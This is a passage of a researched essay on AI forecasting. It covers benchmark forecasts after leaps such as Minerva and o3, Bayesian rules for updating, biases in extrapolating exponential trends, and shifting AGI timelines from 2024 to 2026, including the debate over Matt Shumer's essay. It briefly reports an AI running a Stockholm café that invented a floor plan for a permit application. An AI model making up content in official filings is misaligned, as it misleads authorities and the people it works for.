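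Minerva appeared near the start of the tournament, so most participants could have known about its large leap on MATH when they submitted their final forecasts. They still gave too little probability to the progress that followed on the same benchmark, and so did the superforecasters among them.

The AI Impacts survey of that summer contains similar errors. Respondents' combined forecast was that AI would be able to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, around 2027. ChatGPT could do this in November 2022, and OpenAI's earlier code-writing models could arguably do it at the time of the survey. Respondents also predicted that AI would be able to answer open-ended factual questions in about three years. Within months, ChatGPT was answering such questions for millions of people, though not always correctly.

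These forecasts missed by years, and part of the error was about what AI could already do. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year of deciding to try. Under that definition, several of the tasks were probably feasible when the researchers answered, since AI Impacts had kept every task from the 2016 survey on its list, including any that AI had since mastered. Some respondents must therefore have been out of date about AI outside their own specialities. For them, ChatGPT was partly news about the present, and moving their dates earlier was a correction rather than a prediction of further leaps.

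### Forecasts made afterwards

Steinhardt repeated the exercise in July 2022, after Minerva, this time publishing his own forecasts for June 2023 beside those of other groups. The best scores on that date were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter by GPT-4. He concluded that he and the Metaculus users had done best, and that both had expressed about the right amount of uncertainty. The Hypermind forecasters did worst, because they again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

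The Metaculus and Hypermind results are encouraging evidence that forecasters can learn from a leap. Both groups could see that language models had improved much faster than the 2021 contest had predicted. Metaculus users adjusted enough to be accurate a year later, while Hypermind's forecasts were still too low. Neither group overestimated progress. However, the comparison covers only two benchmarks, and GPT-4 was released in time to make high MMLU forecasts more accurate.

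The most detailed test of forecasts after ChatGPT comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, opened at the end of 2024. In the survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their answers with what happened. The starting scores below include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 while people were still submitting forecasts. The last column divides the actual gain by the gain the median forecaster expected, so a figure above 1 means that progress exceeded the forecast.

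| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

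A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a reference solution by human experts, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gives 1.22 as the 90th percentile of human scores after eight hours of work. Forecasters therefore expected AI to close most of its gap with the best people in one year, and it did. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, those for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The RE-Bench result comes from testing one model on five of the seven problems, so the true best score may have been higher.

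The same people did worse on the wider effects of AI. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that their forecast would still have been too low with a better one. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

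The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from medium to high, which it did. They were closer on hacking and on models acting independently, giving 60% and 65% chances to rating increases that also occurred. But they overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. People who follow AI closely apparently expected others to start paying attention soon.

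### Did forecasters overcorrect?

The benchmark forecasts show little sign that leaps made people expect too much. If they had, the forecasts should have gone from too low to too high after each leap. Forecasts in the 2021 contest were much too low on MATH and MMLU. Of the forecasts made between Minerva and ChatGPT, those by Steinhardt and the Metaculus users were roughly right, and those from Hypermind and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament were too low. By 2025 the errors were smaller and mixed, but progress still beat the forecast by a wide margin on two of five benchmarks.

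SWE-bench Verified is the most likely case of forecasters overcorrecting. o3 had just raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%, and forecasters expected it to rise another 16 points, but it rose 9. Some had reasoned that scores usually climb quickly once they enter the steep part of the curve, and that companies were working hard on this benchmark. However, the overshoot is small, and errors in the benchmark's questions may have kept scores down.

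On FrontierMath, o3 made a far larger jump, from 2% to 24%, and forecasters were right to raise their forecasts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, so o3 had passed it a year early. People who answered afterwards gave much higher figures, and the median over the whole survey was within a percentage point of the result. Anyone who dismissed o3 as a one-off and kept to the earlier forecast would have been much too low.

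These groups consisted of different people, which limits the conclusion. AI Digest found its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, seventeen years before the date from the 2023 survey of researchers. Their forecasts may have been accurate only because people with high expectations chose to answer in a year when progress was fast. However, Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

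No one can yet score the forecasts that moved furthest. Researchers who moved their forecast for HLMI from 2060 to 2047 may have overreacted to ChatGPT, or their new date may still be too late. The 2023 survey's earliest date was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If that year passes without HLMI, it will be only weak evidence against the forecast, because events correctly given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

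## How far one leap should move a forecast

Researchers and forecasters brought their dates forward after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and some onlookers complained that they should have done it sooner. Ten days after GPT-4's release, Chris_Leong (2023) pointed out in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* how early the site's dates had become. One reader replied that people kept criticising such shifts with the phrase "update all the way", where updating means changing a probability in response to evidence. According to the critics, people who had used GPT-3 could have foreseen that its successors would impress them, so they should have changed their forecasts then.

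The reader thought this was unfair to most people, for whom GPT-4 was real evidence. Until they could try a language model themselves, AI news sounded as breathless as the publicity for cryptocurrency scams, and they couldn't tell which systems worked.

A similar argument took place a year earlier. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, quotes Yudkowsky's complaint about people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, agreed that Metaculus users had been too slow. They had just moved a forecast date sharply because of Gato, a DeepMind program that could handle text and play games. Kokotajlo pointed out that Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. But one of the forecasters said his main doubt had been whether anyone would try to build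 a single program that did both. Once Gato removed this doubt, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Whether he should have updated sooner depends on how likely such an attempt should have seemed before Gato.

### Today's probability and tomorrow's

The critics were relying on a rule of probability. If H is a claim and E is a piece of evidence that may turn up tomorrow, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

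Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average is higher, today's probability is too low.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". This person will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But people find it hard to imagine how they will react to something they haven't seen. If this person wrongly guesses that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise their probability to only 20%, their estimate today will be 18%. If the model then turns out to be scary smart, they will jump to 50%, even though they expected it to be that good.

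Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that anyone would build the kind of AI that could cause one. Together, these numbers implied that he would put the danger at only about 8% if such systems existed, but on reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that figure suggests. His essay is about danger, but the same rule applies to the chance of another leap.

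The rule allows people to predict the direction of their next update, though it is often misstated as ruling this out, for example in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026). Carlsmith's counterexample is someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. They have a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero, so their average confidence after reading it is still 99%. Moving to 100% in advance, as "update all the way" might suggest, would be a mistake.

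A forecaster may even expect to become more confident of something that probably won't happen. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be deadly. Their chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign to that effect a mile before the place where it would be. They have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise their risk of death to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing one, which would lower it to zero. Similarly, a forecaster may raise a forecast slightly after most new AI models, provided they would lower it a lot after the occasional disappointment.

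A forecaster's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so they should never see more than a one-in-x chance that it will grow to x times its current value. Suppose someone at 10% thought there was a 60% chance of moving to 20% or more. Since a probability can't go below zero, the average would be at least 12%, and they should already have moved up from 10%. Someone who gives another leap a 1% chance should be at least 90% sure that no evidence will ever bring them to 10%.

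Timelines are usually medians, which don't have to obey the rule. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 55% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 45% chance in 2060, so their median is 2030. If next year's research will settle which date is right, the median has a 45% chance of moving thirty years later and no chance of moving earlier, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. To check whether someone updates too slowly, it is better to track their probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed year.

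Extrapolating the trend in other people's forecasts is also risky. In the thread under Chris_Leong's post, one reader fitted a straight line to the history of the Metaculus AGI date and found that it had moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. If this continued, the predicted date would reach the present in October 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onwards, this would happen on Halloween 2023. Another reader replied that the same data could show one steep fall in early 2022 and little change since. Both dates have passed, and people are still forecasting when AGI will arrive.

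A large move can be predictable just because a forecast is volatile. A commenter on Jotto999's post gave an 80% chance that the Metaculus AGI date would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both happened fairly quickly. The date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, then back to 2038. Correctly predicting a fall in such a forecast therefore doesn't show that it was too high.

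Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old forecast. If the forecast was badly wrong, it is better to say "oops" and correct it, even if a large change makes the earlier reasoning look poor. He more than doubled his own 5% forecast soon after publishing it.

### A test for beliefs that move too much

A forecaster can break the rule by reacting too strongly as well as by moving too late. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a record of someone's changing probabilities. If π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on are the probabilities someone gives to an event over time, then

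movement = (π₁ − π₀)² + (π₂ − π₁)² + …

uncertainty = π × (1 − π)

A forecast's uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. If someone updates correctly, the movement in their forecast must on average equal the fall in its uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should be getting closer to an answer.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability that two coin tosses will both be heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

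Now suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. Three times, they go up to 50% after an impressive model and back to 30% after a dull one. Each of these six changes adds 0.04, so the total movement is 0.24. Their initial uncertainty was only 0.21, and they are still as uncertain as when they started. On average, someone who updated correctly from 30% would move less than this in total by the time they reached a final answer.

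A single record like this proves very little. For an event that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can rule out correct updating with 95% confidence only when movement exceeds 2.07, although they suspect the true cutoff is about 1.31. At 0.04 per swing, it would take 33 swings to reach even the lower cutoff. Larger samples are more informative. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found 20% more movement than correct updating would produce. People who moved too much on one event also tended to move too much on others. Prices on a large sports-betting market moved by about the right amount.

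This suggests that even practised forecasters overreact somewhat to news, but it can't settle the complaint about AI timelines. The test is best at finding beliefs that keep returning towards 50%. The critics alleged a drift towards one outcome, and Augenblick and Rabin write that other tests are better at finding that. The test also doesn't work on forecast dates alone, because a large change in a date may be reasonable if the forecaster was very uncertain at first.

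### A steady field or a jumpy one

Suppose a field is either steady, with an average of 0.1 leaps a year on any given measure, or jumpy, with an average of 0.5. The forecaster doesn't know which, but gives a 20% chance that it is jumpy. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that leaps happen at random, so an earlier leap never causes a later one. The chance of at least one leap in a year is then 1 − e^(−rate), which is 9.52% in a steady field and 39.35% in a jumpy one.

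Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster's chance of a leap in a given year is

0.2 × 39.35% + 0.8 × 9.52% = 7.87% + 7.61% = 15.48%

Suppose the forecaster chooses one measure and one year in advance, and a leap occurs. The chance that the field is jumpy is now the jumpy field's share of that total, 7.87 ÷ 15.48, or 51%. The chance of a leap the next year is

0.51 × 39.35% + 0.49 × 9.52% = 25%

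Now suppose instead that the forecaster was watching 20 independent measures and noticed a leap on one of them. In a steady field, the chance of at least one leap somewhere is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. In a jumpy field, it is 1 − e^(−10), or almost 100%. A leap somewhere was therefore likely in either kind of field. The chance that the field is jumpy rises to only

(0.2 × 100%) ÷ (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 86%) = 22%

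and the chance of a leap next year on any one measure is 0.22 × 39.35% + 0.78 × 9.52%, or 16%. The table includes two further cases.

| What the forecaster has learned | Chance that the field is jumpy | Chance of a leap next year on one given measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 15% |
| The chosen measure had a leap | 51% | 25% |
| The chosen measure had no leap | 14% | 14% |
| At least one of 20 measures had a leap | 22% | 16% |
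| Exactly one of 20 measures had a leap | 0.05% | 10% |

For the chosen measure, the forecaster has a 15% chance of raising the forecast to 25% and an 85% chance of lowering it to 14%, which averages out to the original 15%, as the rule about averages requires. A quiet year is weak evidence, but quiet years are common, and four in a row after the leap would lower the chance of a jumpy field from 51% to 17%, slightly below where it began.

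The last row of the table is the most surprising, because someone who checks all 20 measures and finds exactly one leap should lower their forecast. In a jumpy field, about eight of the 20 should have a leap each year, so a year with only one is strong evidence that the field is steady. Someone who only reads headlines would hear about the leap but not about the 19 measures without one, so they should hardly change their forecast.

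The choice of start year also affects the result when leaps are counted over several years. This example very roughly treats AlexNet, AlphaGo and ChatGPT as the only leaps on a single measure. Each leap multiplies the odds of a jumpy field by 5, and each year multiplies them by e^(−0.4), or 0.67. Three leaps in the eleven years from 2012 to 2022 raise the chance of a jumpy field from 20% to 28%. If the count starts in 2013 instead, there are two leaps in ten years and the chance falls to 10%. People usually start in 2012 because a leap happened then, which makes leaps look more frequent than they were.

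The results also depend on the starting probability. If the forecaster had started with only a 5% chance that the field was jumpy, the leap on the chosen measure would have raised that chance to 18%, and raised the chance of a leap the next year from 11% to 15%. Forecasters can use the historical collections described earlier to choose a starting probability, but the collections differ in how common leaps are.

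One new AI system can raise many scores at once, so 20 AI benchmarks may provide only a few separate chances for a leap. In that case, the right answer is between the results of the two calculations. The statistical model also leaves out the size of the leap, changes in the pace of investment and any effect that one leap has on the next.

### Why the leap happened

A forecaster who knows what caused a leap can do better than this model. If the cause was a method that others can reuse, as with AlexNet, they can reasonably expect quick gains on similar tasks. But these gains are mostly a reason to expect a faster trend, not further leaps above it.

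A leap caused by a sudden rise in spending supports a more cautious forecast. Suppose that a program's score rises by two points for every tenfold increase in spending. If a company goes from spending $1 million to $100 million in a year, the score will leap by four points, but to repeat the leap, the company would have to spend $10 billion. The new level of performance should last, but the pace of further improvement will depend on how much more anyone is willing to pay. Part of AlphaGo's lead came from a sudden rise in spending.

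If a leap came mostly from a new product, as ChatGPT's did, it is strong evidence about what people want but weak evidence about technical progress. It should raise forecasts of revenue and competing products more than forecasts of the next model's abilities. If investment follows, the forecaster should account for its effects separately.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats steady growth in the length of software tasks that AI could complete as a reason to expect fast progress to last longer. But it says GPT-5 probably didn't start from a much better model trained on text, so the gains may have come mainly from reinforcement learning. Those gains could shrink if the underlying model stays the same. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether this read too much into one release, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model rather than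 the most impressive one. The reply was that most of the change in the forecast came from the rest of the year's evidence.

### How people extrapolate

Psychologists have studied whether people expect too much or too little when they extend a trend. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series that grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year and asked for its value in the tenth year. The correct continuation was about 22,000, and 90% of people guessed less than half that.

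*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives a formula that fitted people's forecasts of exponential growth. When a series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by α × e^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. With a β of 0.2, people expect a quantity that doubles at each step to grow by only 15% per step. After ten steps, it will have grown about a thousandfold, while they expect fourfold growth.

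The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth comes from more than the 1975 study, which Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, criticises as flawed research that scientists cite too readily. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential curves. People made similar errors about the spread of coronavirus. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of known cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 46%.

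The way growth is presented strongly affects how well people forecast it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an imaginary outbreak that would reach about a million cases in 30 days. Among people told its growth rate, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. Among those told its doubling time, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, which used a slower outbreak of about 13,000 cases, doubling times reduced the share who guessed too low from 65% to 41%. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found a similar benefit from logarithmic charts, on which steady doubling looks like a straight line. People also do better with falling series, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, so they may extend a falling error rate more accurately than rapidly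 growing computing power.

People make a related error with ordinary trends, called damping, in which they usually forecast values below a rising trend line and above a falling one. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers argued in 2013 that this isn't just a failure to adjust far enough from the last data point, because people exaggerated some shallow trends. They suggested that people expect the amount of growth they usually see around them. If so, damping is sensible where steep trends tend to flatten out, but harmful where they continue.

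Both errors would lead people to expect too little from a field that grows exponentially. Progress that is on trend could then look like a leap, and people who had just seen it could still underestimate what comes next. This fits the complaint that forecasters update in predictable directions, and the benchmark forecasts that turned out too low after Minerva.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. In the steady-or-jumpy example, a leap on a measure chosen in advance was about four times as likely in a jumpy field as in a steady one, while a leap on at least one of 20 measures was only 1.16 times as likely. People will probably overreact to the second kind of leap, which is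 the kind they usually hear about, and may underreact to the first.

*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) studies what happens when people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs. Their beliefs then depend mainly on the latest news and never settle. If the forecaster in the example forgot that jumpy fields were unusual and treated both kinds as equally likely, the leap on the chosen measure would raise the estimated chance of a jumpy field to 81% instead of 51%, and the estimated chance of a leap the next year to 34% instead of 25%.

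Vivid events probably make this worse, because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. Carlsmith reports that when he read a 2023 paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, even though a friend had predicted such systems months earlier and he had agreed. One person's introspection is weak evidence, but a leap that people can see firsthand, such as AlphaGo's match or ChatGPT, is likely to affect them similarly.

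Based on the research, we should expect people to underestimate steady, fast progress and overestimate how much they can learn from one striking event about the next. The same person can easily do both, expecting too little progress before a release and too many leaps after it.

The findings on exponential growth probably apply better to the public than to specialists. Professional AI forecasters often use doubling times and logarithmic charts, which reduce the error. The experiments were also designed so that continuing the curve was correct. A real AI trend may not continue, so a forecaster who expects it to flatten isn't necessarily wrong. The evidence for overreaction applies somewhat better to AI forecasting, since some of it comes from experienced forecasters and real markets.

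Real forecasters also find it harder to learn from their errors than people in a laboratory do, because one result may be misleading. For example, when AI scored below the forecast on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much. Together, different models had solved 87% of the problems, close to the forecast of 88%, so the shortfall in the best single score might have been due to chance.

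## 2024 to 2026: expectations rise and fall with each model release

Few people were this cautious about single results between late 2024 and 2026. Forecasters predicted earlier dates for AGI after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, later dates in the second half of 2025, and earlier dates again in early 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose at a fairly steady pace from September 2024, so opinion changed much more than the rate of progress did.

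### o1, o3 and a hope that faded

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced o3 that December. Developers trained such models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming.

The heads of AI companies responded with very early dates. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) collects several of them. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three. All three stood to gain if investors believed them, but outsiders were excited too, including Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

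Part of the excitement came from extrapolating from an earlier leap. Training models to follow instructions, as OpenAI had done for ChatGPT, had improved them at almost everything users asked for. Many people hoped that training on checkable problems would likewise improve models at messier tasks, but it mostly didn't. During 2025, reasoning models became much better at mathematics and code, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline, because it ruled out one way progress might have been unexpectedly fast.

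The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also made early dates seem more widely accepted than they were. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then improves itself very quickly. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. But by publication, according to Wiblin, the writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story.

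### GPT-5 and the longer dates of late 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its performance was in line with the trend, but much of the public considered it a flop. People who followed the research were more troubled by two doubts about how reasoning models had improved.

One doubt was that over two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models more time to think. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute per question, but the world didn't have enough chips to give every question a hundred minutes. The other doubt was that the training might be very inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning about a problem and then learn only whether its final answer was right, not which steps helped or hurt. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this might use computation only a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text. If both doubts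 were justified, the leap of late 2024 came from gains that developers could not soon repeat.

On Metaculus, the forecast date for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his AI timeline after GPT-5. At the start of 2025, he had thought that much larger training runs might produce a jump, such as AI succeeding at eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. Instead, the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He thought the data could also fit a single jump with o3, followed by progress at close to the older rate.

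Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He moved ten percentage points out of the years before 2029, half into the next four years and half into the time after that. His odds for 2029 fell from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, which means he treated the events of 2025 as roughly half as likely if automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't. His forecast got longer even though progress had sped up, because he had given a substantial chance to even faster progress.

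This was a reasonable response when the expected leap didn't come, but the wider argument about cost turned out to be weaker. OpenAI had spent about $4,500 per question to pass a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and a year later it matched that performance for $11 per question. In an update to Wiblin's review, 80,000 Hours (2026) added that Ord's estimate of a millionth rested on little data from early reasoning models. Redwood Research later found that the cost of having AI complete METR's software tasks had stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person. The models were thinking for much longer mainly because the tasks were longer, and longer tasks would take people more time too.

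### The coding agents of early 2026

The mood was already changing when Wiblin recorded his explanation of the gloom on 29 January 2026. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Two months later, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

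The main cause was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which tens of thousands of programmers tried in December. On the same day in early February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. A Google engineer reported that Anthropic's coding agent had taken one hour to build a rough version of something her team had spent a year considering designs for.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a second review recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) notes that developers had made no visible progress on the obstacles people had been discussing, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job. He thinks steady improvement had made mistakes rare enough for long tasks to succeed. If one mistake ruins the task, as with long answers that count only if every token is right, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% per step raises the chance of finishing a 100-step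 job from 37% to 61%. A programmer who tries the agent again after a few months will therefore experience the steady improvement as a leap.

80,000 Hours considered this explanation in February and did not yet know whether underlying progress had sped up. It expected that people had been too calm in October and that the new urgency was probably excessive.

In January, Wiblin would have been shocked by full automation of AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July, he had moved each judgement about a year earlier. The spread of useful agents and the growth in AI companies' revenue had surprised him, but he had expected METR's task lengths to keep doubling every four months, as they did.

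Anthropic's revenue has also risen suddenly, but it can't keep growing at the same rate for two years. Its annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, and Wiblin calculates that it had been growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that pace it would equal the output of the entire world economy in early 2028. The growth is still strong evidence that businesses find the models useful.

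Wiblin's reason for a longer timeline was how AI had performed in real businesses. Andon Labs had put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no means of cooking them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people also fail, so one loss proves little, but the AI's mistakes suggest that skill at programming had not fully carried over to running a business.

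People could expect transformative AI soon without expecting sudden leaps. Paul Christiano had argued, against Yudkowsky, that crowded fields tend to progress smoothly. In March 2026 he wrote that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends.

### Matt Shumer's argument

On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, posted an essay on the social network X. According to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), it had 73 million views two days later, by a count that is not always reliable. The total later passed 80 million. Shumer (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, compares the moment to February 2020, when few people expected the coronavirus to change their lives within weeks. His argument can be reconstructed in five steps:

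1. AI can now do all the technical work of Shumer's job. He describes an app, leaves for four hours and returns to a finished product.
2. The newest models are a break with the past rather than a further improvement.
3. The length of task that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, so it should be able to work alone for days within a year, weeks within two years and a month or more within three.
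4. AI has begun to help build its successors, which should make progress faster still.
5. Other work done on a screen will follow programming within one to five years.

For the second step, Shumer relies on his impression of GPT-5.3-Codex. He writes that the model had something that felt "for the first time, like judgment" (quoted in the blog post *AI and taste*, 2026). Il Sole 24 Ore read him as claiming a historical discontinuity.

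The third step doesn't depend on any leap. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was nearly five hours. If that doubles every seven months, it reaches about 16 hours (roughly two working days) after one year, 54 hours (seven working days) after two and 177 hours (a working month) after three. Shumer's projection therefore requires only the slower of his two rates. If the estimate doubles every four months, it exceeds a working year after three years. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by May 2026, about six months ahead of the slower projection.

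The argument is much weaker where Shumer goes beyond the trend. In a shorter version for Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), he says that if AI "kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. METR's figures are for the length of tasks that models complete half the time. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of tasks this difficult, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Wiblin expects that models will need several more doublings in task length to complete all of them reliably. Even three doublings at the faster rate would take a year.

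### The replies to Shumer

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained mainly about reliability. His *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* pointed out that Shumer omitted METR's 50% success rate and the fact that its tasks are about coding. Shumer also gave no data for his claim that the finished apps were usually perfect. Marcus still agreed that something had changed, and that people could now leave the newest systems to do more on their own. He quoted a friend who had the same experience as Shumer but stressed that it only worked "sometimes". The friend thought this made the systems more dangerous, because people would stop checking the systems' work.

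Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, called the essay "more testimony than evidence". She noted that American productivity was within its historical range and that Yale researchers had found no discernible disruption of the labour market. These findings are a fair reply to anyone who says that mass job losses have begun, but a weaker one to Shumer, who was mostly predicting what would follow from models only days or months old.

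Olson and Marcus both mention an experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools. It took place in the first half of 2025, before the agents that impressed Shumer, so it can't show that those agents slow people down. But Marcus draws a more lasting lesson from it, that programmers can believe AI has made them faster when it hasn't. Shumer's account of his own work is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, even if it's honest.

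The best objection is that progress in programming may not extend to other work. AllMind's *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* summarises an analysis that emphasises that programmers can run automatic tests to check whether code works. Lawyers and consultants have no comparable tests. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, human experts agreed with each other's gradings only about 71% of the time. Developers will find it harder to train models on work when experts disagree about what is good.

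People had made almost the same inference a year earlier, when they hoped that the gains of o1 and o3 in mathematics and code would spread to other work. They were disappointed, which should have lowered confidence in Shumer's fifth step. The evidence since February is mixed. By July, according to Wiblin, AI graders almost always preferred the best model's work on GDPval to that of professionals. But on a newer benchmark that imitates a month of messy office work, the same model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

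Other critics questioned how quickly AI's abilities would affect people's lives. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argues that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept that AI can complete long and complex tasks, but say that comparing it to a pandemic encourages panic. They see AI as a tool that lets anyone with a phone build things, and would rather governments helped people use it. They disagree with Shumer mainly about whether the change is welcome, so even if they are right, he could be right about its speed.

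Several critics suspected that AI had written the essay. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reports that Megan McArdle of the Washington Post thought this, if true, would support Shumer's argument, because an AI-written article would have drawn so much attention. It would show that AI can write something people want to share, but the dispute was about other abilities.

The expectation of further leaps had effects whether or not it was correct. Olson cites a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, many of whom had laid people off because of what they expected AI to do. Only 2% had cut jobs because of AI they were already using. Share prices fell in November 2025 because investors feared AI was a bubble, and again in February 2026 because they feared Anthropic's new tools would replace established companies.

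### Forecasts that moved in opposite directions

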